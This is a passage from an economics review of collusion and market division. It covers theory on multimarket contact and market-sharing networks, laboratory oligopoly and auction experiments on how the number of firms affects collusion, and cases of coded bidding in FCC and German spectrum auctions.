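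Collusion may be harder in one market because it has more sellers. Suppose two firms compete on price in one market and also face a local firm in a second market of the same size. At a discount factor of 0.60, two equal sellers can collude in a single market but three cannot. A seller with a share s needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s, so the local firm will cooperate if it has 40 percent of its market. The other two firms then each get 30 percent of that market and half of the market they have to themselves, which gives each of them 0.8 of one market's monopoly profit per period. A firm that cheated in both markets would earn twice one market's monopoly profit, but only once. Cooperating for ever is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.6), or the same amount, so collusion just holds. The effect of a third seller in one market therefore depends partly on where else the firms meet.

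More importantly for division, cost differences can create *spheres of influence*. Bernheim and Whinston showed that firms with advantages in different markets can each withdraw towards the markets they serve cheaply. This can happen in the two-product example if the sellers compete on price and buyers consider their versions of each product identical. In the market for A alone, seller 2 has no reason to stay out, so seller 1 has to leave it some of the sales to keep the price at 70, even though seller 2's costs are higher. The most stable split gives seller 2 about 31 percent of sales and needs a discount factor of at least 0.69. When the markets for A and B are linked, seller 2 can give up A entirely, because it would lose its profits on B if it came back. The threshold falls to 0.60, and each product comes only from the lower-cost seller.

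Yu and Luo found that linking markets also helps when such firms compete on quantity. In their single-market model, the cheaper firm pays its rival to stay out, which the two could hardly arrange without talking. With two linked markets, each firm has its own market instead of a payment. Using the numbers from the two-product example, their formulas give a threshold of 0.50 for one market and 0.36 for two linked markets. But linking makes no difference if the cheaper firm in each market sets its output first.

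The irrelevance result also assumes that firms value every extra unit of profit equally. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, argues that managers' pay, taxes and limits on borrowing often make extra profit worth less to a firm the more it already has. Contact in several markets then always helps firms collude, because losing profits in every market at once hurts such a firm more than the separate losses would, and a windfall in every market at once is worth less to it than separate windfalls would be.

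Linking markets can backfire when firms can't tell cheating from weak demand. In one of Thomas's examples, each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of weak demand, which sets off a price war. Collusion fails in both markets 1 time in 16 if the firms treat them separately, but 7 times in 16 if weak demand in either ends collusion in both.

Most of the field studies that Yu and Luo list, covering industries such as airlines, banking and hospitals, associate more contact with higher prices or profits. A US Census Bureau paper, *Multi-Market Contact in International Trade*, finds the same for the prices of American battery exporters. But these studies measure prices among firms that meet. Firms that have divided their markets completely don't meet in any market, so a measure of contact can miss the most successful divisions.

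### Which pairs of firms stay out of each other's markets

So far, either all the firms have divided the markets or none have. Belleflamme and Bloch (2004), in *Market sharing agreements and collusive networks*, studied what happens when firms divide them pair by pair. Each firm has a home market and would enter all the others, but any two firms can agree to stay out of each other's home markets. The resulting network of agreements is stable if no firm wants to end one of its agreements and no two firms want to add one.

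When two firms agree to stay out of each other's home markets, each has one fewer rival at home but loses the profit it made in the other's market. If both markets start with n sellers, each earning π(n) per market, the agreement is worthwhile when π(n − 1) is at least 2π(n). With the demand and cost of the worked example, this is true only when n is 2. Two firms that compete in both markets earn 1,800 each and would earn 2,025 each by separating. With three firms, a pair that separates still faces the third firm in both home markets, so each member's profit falls from 1,012.50 (506.25 in each of two markets) to 900.

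The number of firms therefore matters more for starting a division than for keeping one. Two firms can divide their markets in one step that benefits both. With three or more, no pair gains by going first. If two of the three pairs among three firms separate, all three firms earn more than under open competition, but the two firms that still share markets would each earn more by ending their agreement with the third. A complete division requires every firm to leave every other firm's market, so with five firms, ten pairs must separate. In this example, the only stable networks for three or more firms are complete division and no division, and the model has no process that moves firms from one to the other.

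Other kinds of demand allow partial divisions. Belleflamme and Bloch showed that stable networks consist of groups in which each firm stays out of the others' home markets. These groups must exceed a minimum size, and no two can be the same size. In Roldán's five-firm example with exponentially falling demand, the firms can form one group of five, a group of four with one firm outside, or groups of three and two. Firms in the group of two refuse to merge with the group of three because the larger group's markets have fewer sellers and are more profitable, so a firm from the smaller group would give up more by leaving one than it would gain at home.

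The theory treats the agreements as binding, which tacit ones are not. It also examines them one at a time, but a firm can earn more by dropping all its agreements at once while the others keep theirs. In the worked example with three firms, it would earn 2,306 instead of 2,025. Of Roldán's three networks, only the groups of three and two pass this stricter test. Firms that don't communicate would have to rely on the threat of retaliation to hold the larger groups together.

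## Experiments with people in markets of two to eight firms

In a laboratory market, each participant runs one firm, chooses a price or quantity every round, and is paid in proportion to the firm's profit. The experimenter sets costs and demand, so researchers can calculate the Nash and joint-monopoly benchmarks exactly, which is rarely possible for a real industry. The experimenter can also add a firm and try to hold the rest of the market fixed. Nearly all of these experiments test for high prices rather than market division.

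### Two are few and four are many

The best-known result comes from *Two are Few and Four are Many* by Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler (2004). They assigned 84 participants to Cournot markets of two, three, four or five firms, with six markets of each size. Participants stayed in the same group for 25 rounds and could not communicate.

Total output averaged 0.89 of the Nash level with two firms, 0.99 with three, 0.98 with four and 1.05 with five. A figure below 1 means the firms held back output. Full collusion would give 0.75 with two firms but 0.60 with five, so the collusion index is a fairer comparison. Horstmann calculated the index for prices in this experiment, and it was 0.40 with two firms, 0.03 with three, 0.07 with four and −0.11 with five. Most of the fall comes between two firms and three.

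The average of 0.40 does not describe a typical pair, because most pairs did not collude. Huck and his colleagues also classified each market by whether its total output was closest to joint monopoly, Nash, or the price-taking outcome, in which firms treat the price as given and expand until the price equals cost. They classed two of the six duopolies as collusive, and none of the 18 larger markets. With only 18 larger markets, though, a true collusion rate as high as 15 percent could have produced none.

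Huck and his colleagues warned against treating any number of firms as a universal threshold, because the threshold also depends on the market's rules and structure. Later experiments support this warning, with average scores for four-firm markets ranging from −0.80 to 0.43.

Nearly all participants in such experiments are students, but Waichman and colleagues (2014) also recruited managers for Cournot markets of two and three firms. According to Horstmann's figures, managers scored −0.05 in two-firm markets and −0.06 in three-firm markets, while students scored −0.15 and −0.27. Neither group therefore colluded on average at either market size.

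### When firms set prices

In *Price competition and market concentration*, Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy (2000) ran Bertrand markets of two, three and four firms with identical products. The index was 0.26 with two firms, 0.07 with three and 0.08 with four. Participants faced new competitors in each of the ten rounds, so nobody could reward or punish a rival. Something other than the threat of retaliation therefore caused the gap between two firms and three.

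One possible explanation, which Hanaki and Masiliūnas point out, is that when the lowest price wins, a larger group is more likely to include someone who sets a low one. If each rival independently has a 30 percent chance of undercutting a given price, that price wins 70 percent of the time against one rival and 34 percent of the time against three. High prices therefore earn less on average in a larger group, even if nobody thinks about the future.

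*Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies* (Orzen, 2025; first appeared in 2008) helps to separate the two causes. Some groups of two and four firms stayed together for 90 rounds, and others changed members every round. The index fell from 0.11 with two firms to −0.01 with four in the changing groups, and from 0.35 to −0.03 in the fixed groups. About two-thirds of the drop in the fixed groups therefore came from meeting the same rivals repeatedly.

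Information about rivals also matters, mainly for pairs. In price-setting markets that Fouraker and Siegel ran in the early 1960s, pairs scored 0.41 with full information about each other and 0.15 with less. Groups of three scored 0.04 with full information and 0.02 with less.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, extended the experiments to larger groups by putting 168 students into markets of two, four, six and eight firms. In each market, 300 simulated customers bought one unit each from the cheapest firm, at any price up to 100. Production cost nothing, and firms that tied for the lowest price shared the sales. The Nash price is essentially zero and the joint-monopoly price is 100, so the index is the selling price divided by 100.

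Without communication, it was 0.50 with two firms, 0.06 with four, 0.03 with six and 0.01 with eight. Prices in markets with four or more firms came close to the Nash price within five rounds. Pairs kept prices well above cost but did not settle on a common price. They never sold at 100, and they sold at 99 in only 2 percent of rounds.

The stability condition cannot explain why four firms did so badly. After round 20, each round had a five-in-six chance of leading to another, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. That is above the 0.75 that four firms with identical products need to sustain the full monopoly price. Cheating was also easy to detect, because everyone saw every firm's price after each round.

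### What talking changes

In the second half of the experiment, Fonseca and Normann kept the same groups together for 24 more rounds and let them exchange typed messages for a minute before each round. The messages were not binding and the payoffs stayed the same, but prices rose in all 24 markets.

| Firms | Discount factor needed | Average price without talk | Average price with talk | Gain from talk | Average length of an agreement to charge 100 (rounds) |
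|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 | 3.6 |

Even before they could talk, four firms had enough reason to collude and could see one another's prices. Talking gave them what they had lacked, a way to settle on a price and some assurance that the others would stick to it. In 14 of the 24 markets, every firm charged 100 in the first round in which they could talk.

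In a few groups, the firms instead took turns, with a different firm each round charging 99 and winning all the sales while the others charged 100. This is a kind of market division, by round instead of by territory. Rotating earns firms slightly less than all charging 100, but Fonseca and Normann saw no firm break a rotation. Firms hardly ever coordinated on anything without talking, even in pairs.

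Talk also helped groups recover from cheating. In eight of the 19 cases where a firm undercut a common price of 100 by one, the group kept the price at 99 or above in the next round. Larger groups could struggle to agree on a response. One group of eight charged 100 for 12 rounds before a firm went to 99 and apologised. As others began to undercut, one participant wrote "this is your last chance before i start hitting 0", while another argued that everyone would earn more by sticking to 100. By the time someone charged zero, it was too late to restore discipline, and the price averaged 38 over the last seven rounds.

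Medium-sized groups gained most from talking because they achieved almost nothing without it and could still hold an agreement together. Pairs already reached half of the monopoly price without talking, and groups of eight often lost what they had agreed. But the evidence for a peak at four firms is fairly thin. With six markets of each size, the difference in gains between pairs and groups of four was borderline significant, and the gains of the two larger sizes were indistinguishable from those of pairs.

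The pattern is different in Cournot markets. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) compared markets of two, four and six firms and found that the number of firms made no significant difference once they could talk. The gain from talking therefore kept growing up to six firms, although more slowly. Pairs of firms gained least from talking in both kinds of market.

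Studies of prosecuted cartels find no simple relationship between the number of firms in an industry and the likelihood of collusion. Tacit collusion may explain why. If two firms can keep prices fairly high without communicating, they have less reason to risk a fine by meeting, and an authority that looks only for meetings will miss them.

Talking also kept prices high after it stopped. Fonseca and Normann ran six more four-firm markets in the reverse order, with talk first and silence second. The average price in the silent phase was 67, compared with 6 in the four-firm markets that had not yet talked. Practice alone does not explain this, since four-firm groups that stayed silent throughout averaged 2.8 in the first phase and 5.7 in the second. A group's history can therefore matter more than its size. An observer who saw only the silent phase would have seen tacit collusion and might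 have concluded that four firms are few enough for it to arise without earlier talk.

### Three firms and four

Competition authorities often have to decide whether to allow a merger that leaves three firms in a market instead of four. The University of Passau's *Working paper on intensity of competition in telecommunications markets* announced a pooled analysis of earlier experiments that found no loss of competition when the number of firms fell from four to three. The notice gave the merger of the German mobile operators E-Plus and O2 as a case where this would matter.

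Horstmann's pooled analysis gave the same result. Two-firm markets scored 0.26 higher on the price index than three-firm markets, which scored only 0.02 higher than four-firm markets. However, only three of the pooled experiments included both three-firm and four-firm markets. The first three rows of the table show those experiments, and the last two show a new experiment that Horstmann ran to check the result.

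| Experiment | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dufwenberg and Gneezy, prices, 10 rounds | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Davis (2009), prices, 220 rounds | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Huck and colleagues, quantities, 25 rounds | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| New experiment, prices, 60 rounds | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| New experiment, quantities, 60 rounds | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the older experiments, groups of three firms were already close to the Nash benchmark, so adding a fourth could have reduced collusion only slightly. These experiments therefore don't show whether a fourth firm would make a larger difference in markets where three firms collude more.

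The new experiment had 212 participants. The firms sold differentiated products, and everyone saw each rival's price, quantity and profit. Groups of three colluded a good deal under these conditions, so a fourth firm could have reduced collusion noticeably. Horstmann estimated that adding a fourth firm lowered the index by 0.14, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.33 to a rise of 0.05. A further experiment with 84 participants gave one firm in each market a better product. The index was 0.33 with three firms and 0.24 with four, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

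In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined a meta-analysis with two experiments. They found that collusion falls from two firms to three and again from three to four, whether firms are equal or unequal and whether they compete on price or quantity. The two experiments had 368 participants, compared with 296 in Horstmann's two earlier experiments. The earlier estimates had all been in the same direction, so the difference most likely became clear because the sample was larger.

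A threshold number of firms found in one kind of market also applies poorly to others. In these experiments, four firms setting prices scored 0.43, slightly more than the two-firm markets of Huck and his colleagues. Differences between firms mattered too. Giving one firm a better product cut the index for profits from 0.61 to 0.32 in three-firm price markets and from 0.39 to 0.21 in four-firm ones. This reduced collusion about as much as going from two firms to three.

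### Is it the number or the incentives?

Adding a firm to a standard Cournot market also weakens the incentive to collude. Hanaki and Masiliūnas designed their experiment to hold that incentive fixed, and their results are the main challenge to the idea that the number of firms itself affects collusion.

They made each firm's price depend on the average output of its rivals instead of the total:

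price = 81 − own output − 3 × average output of rivals

With three rivals, each participant is in an ordinary four-firm market. When there is only one rival, that rival's output counts three times, as if one person were running three firms. Each firm produces 10 units under full collusion and 16 at the Nash benchmark. These outputs, the profits at both points and the Friedman index are the same for every group size.

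Hanaki and Masiliūnas recruited 360 participants, who played for 20 rounds in fixed groups. In standard markets, output was 1.02 times the Nash equilibrium level with two firms and 1.30 times with four, which is the usual effect of adding firms. In the markets with equal payoffs, the ratio was 0.98 with two firms, 0.99 with three and 1.00 with four. Hanaki and Masiliūnas concluded that the effect in earlier experiments came from changes in incentives, or from the position of the benchmark outcomes within the range of choices.

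An older public goods experiment supports them. Isaac and Walker (1988) found that people contributed less to a shared pot in groups of ten than in groups of four, but the difference disappeared when the return on each contribution was the same in both group sizes.

The finding of no effect is also reasonably precise. Hanaki and Masiliūnas estimate that going from two firms to four with equal payoffs lowered the collusion index by 0.05, and that a fall of more than about 0.15 is unlikely. The labels on the screen had a larger effect. Half of the groups saw a scale on which higher numbers meant less output, which raised the index by 0.24. Participants seem to have liked the number 10, which stood for 18 units on one scale and 14 on the other.

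But there was hardly any collusion in this experiment that the number of firms could have affected. Even in the standard markets, pairs had an index of −0.10. The effect of the number of firms in those markets came from groups of four, which produced far more than the Nash level and scored −0.80. Hanaki and Masiliūnas explain this with a model in which people usually choose better-paying options but make mistakes. Participants in standard markets could choose any output from 0 to 50. Someone choosing at random would average 25, which is close to the Nash output of 26.67 for a firm in a pair but well above the 16 for a firm in a group of four. With a realistic amount of error, the model predicts an average of 20.6 in groups of four, or 1.29 times the Nash level, almost exactly what they observed.

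So part of the effect of the number of firms in standard experiments may have little to do with collusion, because careless choices can look more competitive in larger groups. In the equal-payoff markets, the range of possible outputs ran from 8 to 24 with the Nash output in the middle, so mistakes no longer pushed the average in one direction. Hanaki and Masiliūnas changed the range and the labels along with the payoffs, so comparing the two kinds of market cannot separate the effects of these changes.

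Every group had the payoffs of a four-firm market, which gave a Friedman index (a measure of the incentive to collude) of 0.64, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary pair. If pairs had little reason to collude, any advantage they have in coordinating would be hard to see. The game also had a fixed end, after which nobody could retaliate. A stronger test would give groups of four the incentives of an ordinary pair and let them play long enough for some to collude.

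The groups also differed in ways the averages don't show. With equal payoffs, participants chose a collusive output in 5.8 of the 20 rounds in pairs, 4.1 in threes and 3.0 in fours. Pairs also made more very competitive choices, so the averages came out the same. Some pairs may have colluded. But one rival's output also varies more from round to round than the average of three rivals' outputs, so a participant who simply responds to the last round will vary their own output more in a pair than in a group of four. The spread of choices matters as well as the average when assessing the chance that a particular group will collude, but Hanaki and Masiliūnas's data don't show how much of the spread was deliberate.

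A much older experiment by Dolbear and colleagues (1968) points the other way. They ran price-setting markets with differentiated products and, as Fonseca and Normann note, kept the incentive to collude the same regardless of the number of firms. By Horstmann's figures, the Friedman index was 1.25 for both two and four firms, higher than in either of Hanaki and Masiliūnas's designs. The Nash price also lay at the same point between the price-taking price and the monopoly price for both market sizes. Yet the collusion index was 0.30 in 18 pairs and −0.04 in nine groups of four.

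This is what one would expect if the number of firms itself matters once the incentive is strong enough for pairs to collude. The gap could be chance, since it comes from one small experiment and Horstmann had only the averages. Still, it is a reason to doubt that Hanaki and Masiliūnas settled the matter. They showed that incentives and the layout of the choices can produce a number effect on their own, but not that a larger group would collude as easily as a smaller one when both have good reason to.

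### Longer games

Most of these experiments lasted between 10 and 60 rounds, which may be too few for people to learn to collude. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2015) extended the game to 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. (Daniel Friedman is not the economist the Friedman index is named after.) Participants ran Cournot firms in groups of two or three. They did not know how profits depended on output, but after each round they saw how much every firm had produced and earned.

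For about 50 rounds, the groups competed fiercely. Participants tended to copy whichever firm had earned the most. As long as the price is above cost, the firm with the largest output earns the most, so copying it raises output until profits disappear. An experiment that ended after these rounds would have shown no collusion.

Then output began to fall. It often reached the Nash level after about 100 rounds and kept falling. Pairs ended up close to full collusion, and groups of three produced, on average, well below the Nash level.

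The participants reached this outcome without reasoning about threats. They never learned which output would earn most against a given choice by their rivals, so they had no clear idea what the Nash benchmark was. They seem to have adopted two simple habits: matching the average output of the others, and repeating their last change in output if profit had risen or reversing it if profit had fallen. Matching works as punishment when a firm expands, because the others soon expand too, and as forgiveness when that firm cuts back, because the others also cut back.

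Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the experiment with groups of two and four in *From Imitation to Collusion*, a comment with the same main title as the original paper. They used the straight-line demand of most earlier studies and kept each group together for all 1,200 rounds. Three of the six pairs sustained roughly the monopoly output, and the other three settled near the Nash level. None of the six groups of four became permanently collusive. One came close at about round 800 but then returned to the Nash level, and three others stayed near the price-taking outcome throughout.

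Short experiments do understate collusion, but here they did so about equally for pairs and groups of four. A collusion index calculated from average outputs rose from −0.51 in the first 50 rounds to 0.45 in the last 400 for pairs, and from −1.25 to −0.33 for groups of four. Both increases were a little over 0.9, but groups of four started so much lower that they never reached zero. More rounds would probably not have raised their index further, because their output stopped falling after about 600 rounds.

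Even pairs do not always collude after long play, as the table above shows for Davis's 220-round price markets. Being able to react faster does not replace experience either. Horstmann let some groups of two and three change their prices or quantities at any moment for about half an hour. Their index was 0.11 lower than that of groups that played 60 separate rounds, although in theory being able to respond to cheating instantly should make collusion easier.

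Together, the two long experiments put the boundary for collusion between three firms and four, but they used different markets. Neither experiment included three firms with straight-line demand or four firms with the curved demand that Friedman and colleagues used. Only six groups of four were tested, so the absence of collusion among them is consistent with a true rate of nearly 40 percent.

The difference in markets makes it less likely that the groups of four failed to collude because their incentives were weaker. The groups of three faced curved demand, which makes cheating on a collusive arrangement unusually profitable. The Friedman index, which is higher when the incentive to collude is stronger, is about 0.49 for the groups of three that learned to collude and 0.64 for the groups of four that did not. This supports the view that group size itself matters. However, Oechssler and colleagues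 caution that the monopoly output in the curved-demand market was also the lowest output anyone could choose, so participants may have found it just by moving the slider to the end.

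## Experiments and auctions in which bidders split the market

Most of the experiments so far gave firms a single market, so they had nothing to divide. In an auction of several lots, bidders can split the lots among themselves, and the results show who left which lot to whom. In a simultaneous ascending auction, all the lots go on sale together, everyone sees the bids, and bidding stays open on every lot until nobody raises any price. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began selling radio spectrum in 1994 and typically used this format.

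### How bids alone can divide the lots

Brusco and Lopomo (2002), in *Collusion via Signalling in Simultaneous Ascending Bid Auctions with Heterogeneous Objects*, showed that bidders can divide the lots at low prices using only their bids. With two bidders and two lots, each bidder opens on the lot it values more. If they open on different lots, both stop bidding. If one later bids on the other's lot, the other retaliates by bidding on the first bidder's lot, and they return to ordinary competition.

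Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions* gives an example with a minimum bid of 1. Bidder 1 values lot A at 96 and lot B at 72, while bidder 2 values them at 6 and 54. If they compete, bidder 1 wins A for 6 and B for 54. If they signal, bidder 1 opens on A, bidder 2 opens on B, and each wins its lot for 1, so the seller receives 2 instead of 60.

Bidder 1 would have earned 108 by competing, instead of 95. But it has learned only that bidder 2 prefers B, not how much bidder 2 values each lot. If every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, competing for both lots would earn bidder 1 about 75 on average, less than the 95 it earns by stopping.

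Both bidders may want the same lot. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 38 and B at 8, and bidder 2 values them at 36 and 29. Both start by bidding on A and raise its price to 8. Bidder 2 then switches to B, because winning B for 1 would earn it 28, while winning A for 9 would earn it 27. The bidding ends with bidder 1 getting A for 8 and bidder 2 getting B for 1. If they had competed for both lots, each would have won the same lot as it does here, but A would have sold for 36 and B for 8. The bidding settles who gets which lot, whereas firms that divide a market without communicating usually have to guess.

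Brusco and Lopomo found that bidders have less room to collude as the number of bidders per lot rises. When more than two bidders want two lots, their strategy is to compete until only two remain, who then take one lot each. The others drop out only when prices reach what the lots are worth to them, so the remaining two save little by splitting. In Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's auctions, signalling should cut the average combined price of the two lots from 65 to 14 with two bidders, but only from 131 to 129 with five. A larger group could in principle still divide a larger set of lots.

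### Two bidders and five

Kwasnica and Sherstyuk tested this with 120 groups of students at five universities. Each group stayed together for up to 25 auctions of two lots. Its members did not know when the series would end and could communicate only by bidding. Every bidder drew new private values between 1 and 100 for each auction. In some groups, winning both lots was worth an extra 50 or 101.

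The researchers called a group collusive if it paid, on average, less than half of what competing bidders would have paid without the extra value. The table shows prices for both lots together, and its competitive price includes the extra value.

| Bidders | Extra value of winning both | Groups | Collusive groups | Competitive price | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 48 | 13 | 65 | 53 |
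| 2 | 50 | 22 | 6 | 122 | 66 |
| 2 | 101 | 27 | 2 | 177 | 129 |
| 5 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 131 | 134 |
| 5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 167 | 156 |
| 5 | 101 | 9 | 0 | 208 | 188 |

(Three of the groups in the last row had only three bidders.)

Twenty-one of the 97 pairs colluded, and none of the 23 larger groups did. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk used the stricter standard because low prices are weaker evidence of collusion in the groups where lots were worth more together. Some bidders in those groups did not realise that they should bid more than each lot was worth alone.

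Among pairs with no extra value at stake, 10 of the 18 that had taken part in the auction before colluded, compared with 3 of the 30 that were new to it. Only six of the 23 larger groups had any experience, so the difference in totals between two bidders and five may partly reflect experience. Still, the larger groups with no extra value at stake paid slightly more than the competitive price, and their prices varied little.

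The collusive pairs behaved much as the theory predicts. With no extra value at stake, they split the lots in more than 80 percent of auctions. In these pairs, 20 of the 26 bidders opened on their preferred lot at least three-quarters of the time, compared with 14 of the 70 bidders in the other pairs.

When the lots were worth more together, splitting them would have wasted the extra value. The collusive pairs mostly took turns instead, with one bidder winning both lots in more than 70 percent of auctions. An extra value of 50 did not make collusion rarer, but an extra value of 101 did, even though taking turns was worth the most at that level. Turn-taking requires one bidder to give up both lots first and trust the other to do the same next time. This risk cannot fully explain the difference, because six of the 22 pairs with an extra value of 50 also colluded.

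Kwasnica and Sherstyuk added bidders without adding lots, so their result could reflect either the size of the group or the shortage of lots. Five bidders had almost nothing to gain from signalling. They could have gained from taking turns at the minimum price, which would have raised their share of the largest possible surplus from 19 percent to 59 percent when no extra value was at stake, but no group managed it. Fear of being cheated is only part of the explanation, since bidders could retaliate within the same auction. Taking turns also required four bidders to sit out each time and all five to understand the same rotation.

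The evidence of retaliation is weaker. In 79 cases, a bidder bid more than its valuation in at least two auctions, and only one of these bidders was in a collusive group. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk suggest that some of them were punishing rivals, because these bids usually followed a rival's bids on both lots. But competing bidders also bid on both lots, so the order of the bids is only weak evidence of punishment.

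### Three firms with a market each

Freitag and colleagues removed the shortage by giving three firms three markets. In their main experiment, 300 participants ran Cournot firms for 20 rounds. Each firm had a home market in its own colour and could sell only there for the first five rounds. After that, every firm could sell in every market. The colours and the early rounds made one division obvious, in which each firm stayed in its home market.

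In some groups, members saw each rival's output in every market, so they could identify an intruder, while in others they saw only their rivals' combined output. Some groups could also exchange typed messages once, for three minutes after round 10. The competitive price was 20 and the joint-monopoly price 38. The table shows average prices over the last ten rounds, with the collusion index in brackets.

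| What firms saw | No chat | One chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' combined output | 21.8 (0.10) | 33.8 (0.77) |
| Each rival's output | 23.7 (0.21) | 34.1 (0.78) |

Market sharing was very rare without the chat. Groups that kept prices up mostly did so by limiting output in every market. With the chat, 53 percent of groups agreed to keep to their home markets. In one conversation, the participants compared selling 12 units in every market with selling 36 at home, and chose the second because it "is easier".

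The firms therefore needed to know who should take which market and to have some assurance that the others would stay in their own. Prices rose only slightly in the groups that used the chat without reaching an agreement, and threats were rare. Being able to identify an intruder helped a little when firms could not talk, but made no clear difference when they could.

Freitag and colleagues also found no sign that agreements to divide markets broke down more easily than agreements to share each market and limit output, although in theory three firms need more patience to sustain division. Agreements that three firms made in the chat lasted seven rounds on average when they had several markets, compared with four in further sessions with a single market.

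A fourth market that was no one's home market had no noticeable effect on prices. After the chat, many groups kept their home markets and agreed to limit output in the fourth instead of competing there.

The experiment does not show how two would have behaved, because every group had three firms. The participants also knew that the game would last 20 rounds, which may have discouraged silent cooperation.

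### Two firms with home markets

Cracau and Sadrieh tested pairs of firms in a similar setting, with no communication. Each firm had a home market but could enter its rival's. In 29.5 percent of rounds, each firm sold in only one market and left the other to its rival, and this became more common over time. Pairs that divided the markets in one round did so again in the next about nine times out of ten.

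Comparing this with the three-firm experiment suggests that adding a firm has a large effect, but the incentives were also very different. Cracau and Sadrieh's firms chose both prices and quantities, which made competition intense. A firm earned about 2,012 per round when the markets were divided and 307 when both firms entered both markets. Firms learned who had entered before they set their prices, so a firm that entered its rival's market alone earned only 189 more than it would have by staying in its own. These profits give a Friedman index (the measure of the incentive to collude) of about 9, compared with 0.5 in the three-firm experiment.

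When pairs met in the same market, they competed so fiercely that each firm earned only 165 there, compared with 318 in an earlier experiment where the two firms had a single market. The higher average profits came entirely from firms staying in separate markets.

Charging firms to enter the other market had opposite effects depending on how long the access lasted. With a fee of 100 for each round, the firms divided the markets in 42 percent of rounds. With a fee of 500 for five rounds, they did so in only 16 percent. The cost per round was the same, but firms bought the five-round access about 77 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for single-round access. Cracau and Sadrieh suggest that rivals saw the longer commitment as a sign of aggression. A firm that bought access only to be able to retaliate might therefore provoke the competition it feared.

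### When meeting in several markets reduces cooperation

Cracau and Sadrieh also review earlier experiments on firms that meet in several markets. In the 1980s, Feinberg and Sherman compared participants who faced the same rivals in every market with others who faced different rivals in each. Meeting the same rivals raised prices and profits.

Phillips and Mason (1992) linked two different Cournot markets and found that collusion rose in the market where cooperation was harder and fell in the one where it was easier. The fall is easy to miss in an average across both markets. In later work, they found that a mild price cap in one market increased collusion in the other, while a very strict cap reduced it.

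Güth and colleagues (2010), however, found little evidence that firms cooperate more when they meet in several markets, and *Experimental Multimarket Contact Inhibits Cooperation* (2016) reported that such contact reduced cooperation.

Cason and Davis (1995) gave each of three firms a cost advantage in a different market, which in theory favours spheres of influence. Participants could also send non-binding messages about prices, and experienced participants used them to coordinate who supplied which market. This result is therefore closer to that of Freitag and colleagues' chat groups than to market division without communication.

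### Coded bids in spectrum auctions

Bidders have also divided lots outside the laboratory. Cramton and Schwartz (2000), in *Collusive Bidding*, describe how firms in FCC auctions used bids to tell rivals which licences to avoid and punished those that ignored the message. For a companion paper, *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (1999), they searched the 23,157 bids from an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997.

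In one dispute, the telephone companies USWest and McLeod kept outbidding each other for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which the FCC had numbered market 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 since round 24. USWest used the last three digits to show McLeod that the bid was retaliation for competing in Rochester.

McLeod paid $58,000 more than its old bid to regain Waterloo, and then bid on Rochester again. USWest answered with a bid of $62,378 in Marshalltown, Iowa, another market where McLeod was ahead. USWest also raised its bid on Rochester to $1,059,000, and this time McLeod gave up.

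Cramton and Schwartz counted 19 of 37 such episodes as successful, meaning that the bidder won the disputed licence soon after retaliating. Bidders succeeded at about the same rate with coded digits (12 of 23 episodes) as without them (7 of 14), since a sudden bid on a rival's licence can be clear enough without a code.

The auction had 153 registered bidders, but it offered 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 local markets. On average, only 2.4 firms bid on the two unrestricted licences in a market during the first five rounds. As in Brusco and Lopomo's theory, the number of bidders per lot matters more for tacit division than the size of the whole auction. Retaliation also needs only two firms, because one can place a retaliatory bid that the other understands.

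Six of the bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40 percent of the available spectrum, weighted by population. They paid $2.50 per resident for the unrestricted licences, while other bidders paid $4.34. The six still paid significantly less after Cramton and Schwartz adjusted for differences between markets.

However, the licences that firms won after successful signalling were not noticeably cheaper than others. Firms may have signalled mainly where competition was strongest, and the threat of retaliation may have kept prices down elsewhere. The evidence shows that bidders used these tactics, but the cost to the government is uncertain.

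The FCC fined the bidder Mercury PCS $650,000 in 1997 for bids whose final digits revealed its strategy. It later introduced rules that limit which bids firms can choose and, in some auctions, hide bidders' identities. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, note that such rules should, in theory, make tacit collusion harder.

Kwasnica and Sherstyuk also cite research by Jehiel and Moldovanu on Germany's 1999 mobile spectrum auction, in which two large companies split the spectrum after only two rounds of bidding. The government offered ten blocks and required every new bid to exceed the last by at least 10 percent. Mannesmann opened at 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Raising 18.18 million by 10 percent gives about 20 million, so its rival T-Mobil could read the bids as an offer to split the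 blocks evenly at the same price. T-Mobil bid 20 million on the cheaper five and did not bid on the others.

### Why detected cartels have more members

The clearest examples of silent division so far involve two bidders or two firms. In *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, Davies and Olczak (2008) examined 41 cartels that the European Commission successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. These cartels were larger, with six members on average and a median of five, and their members were often very unequal in size.

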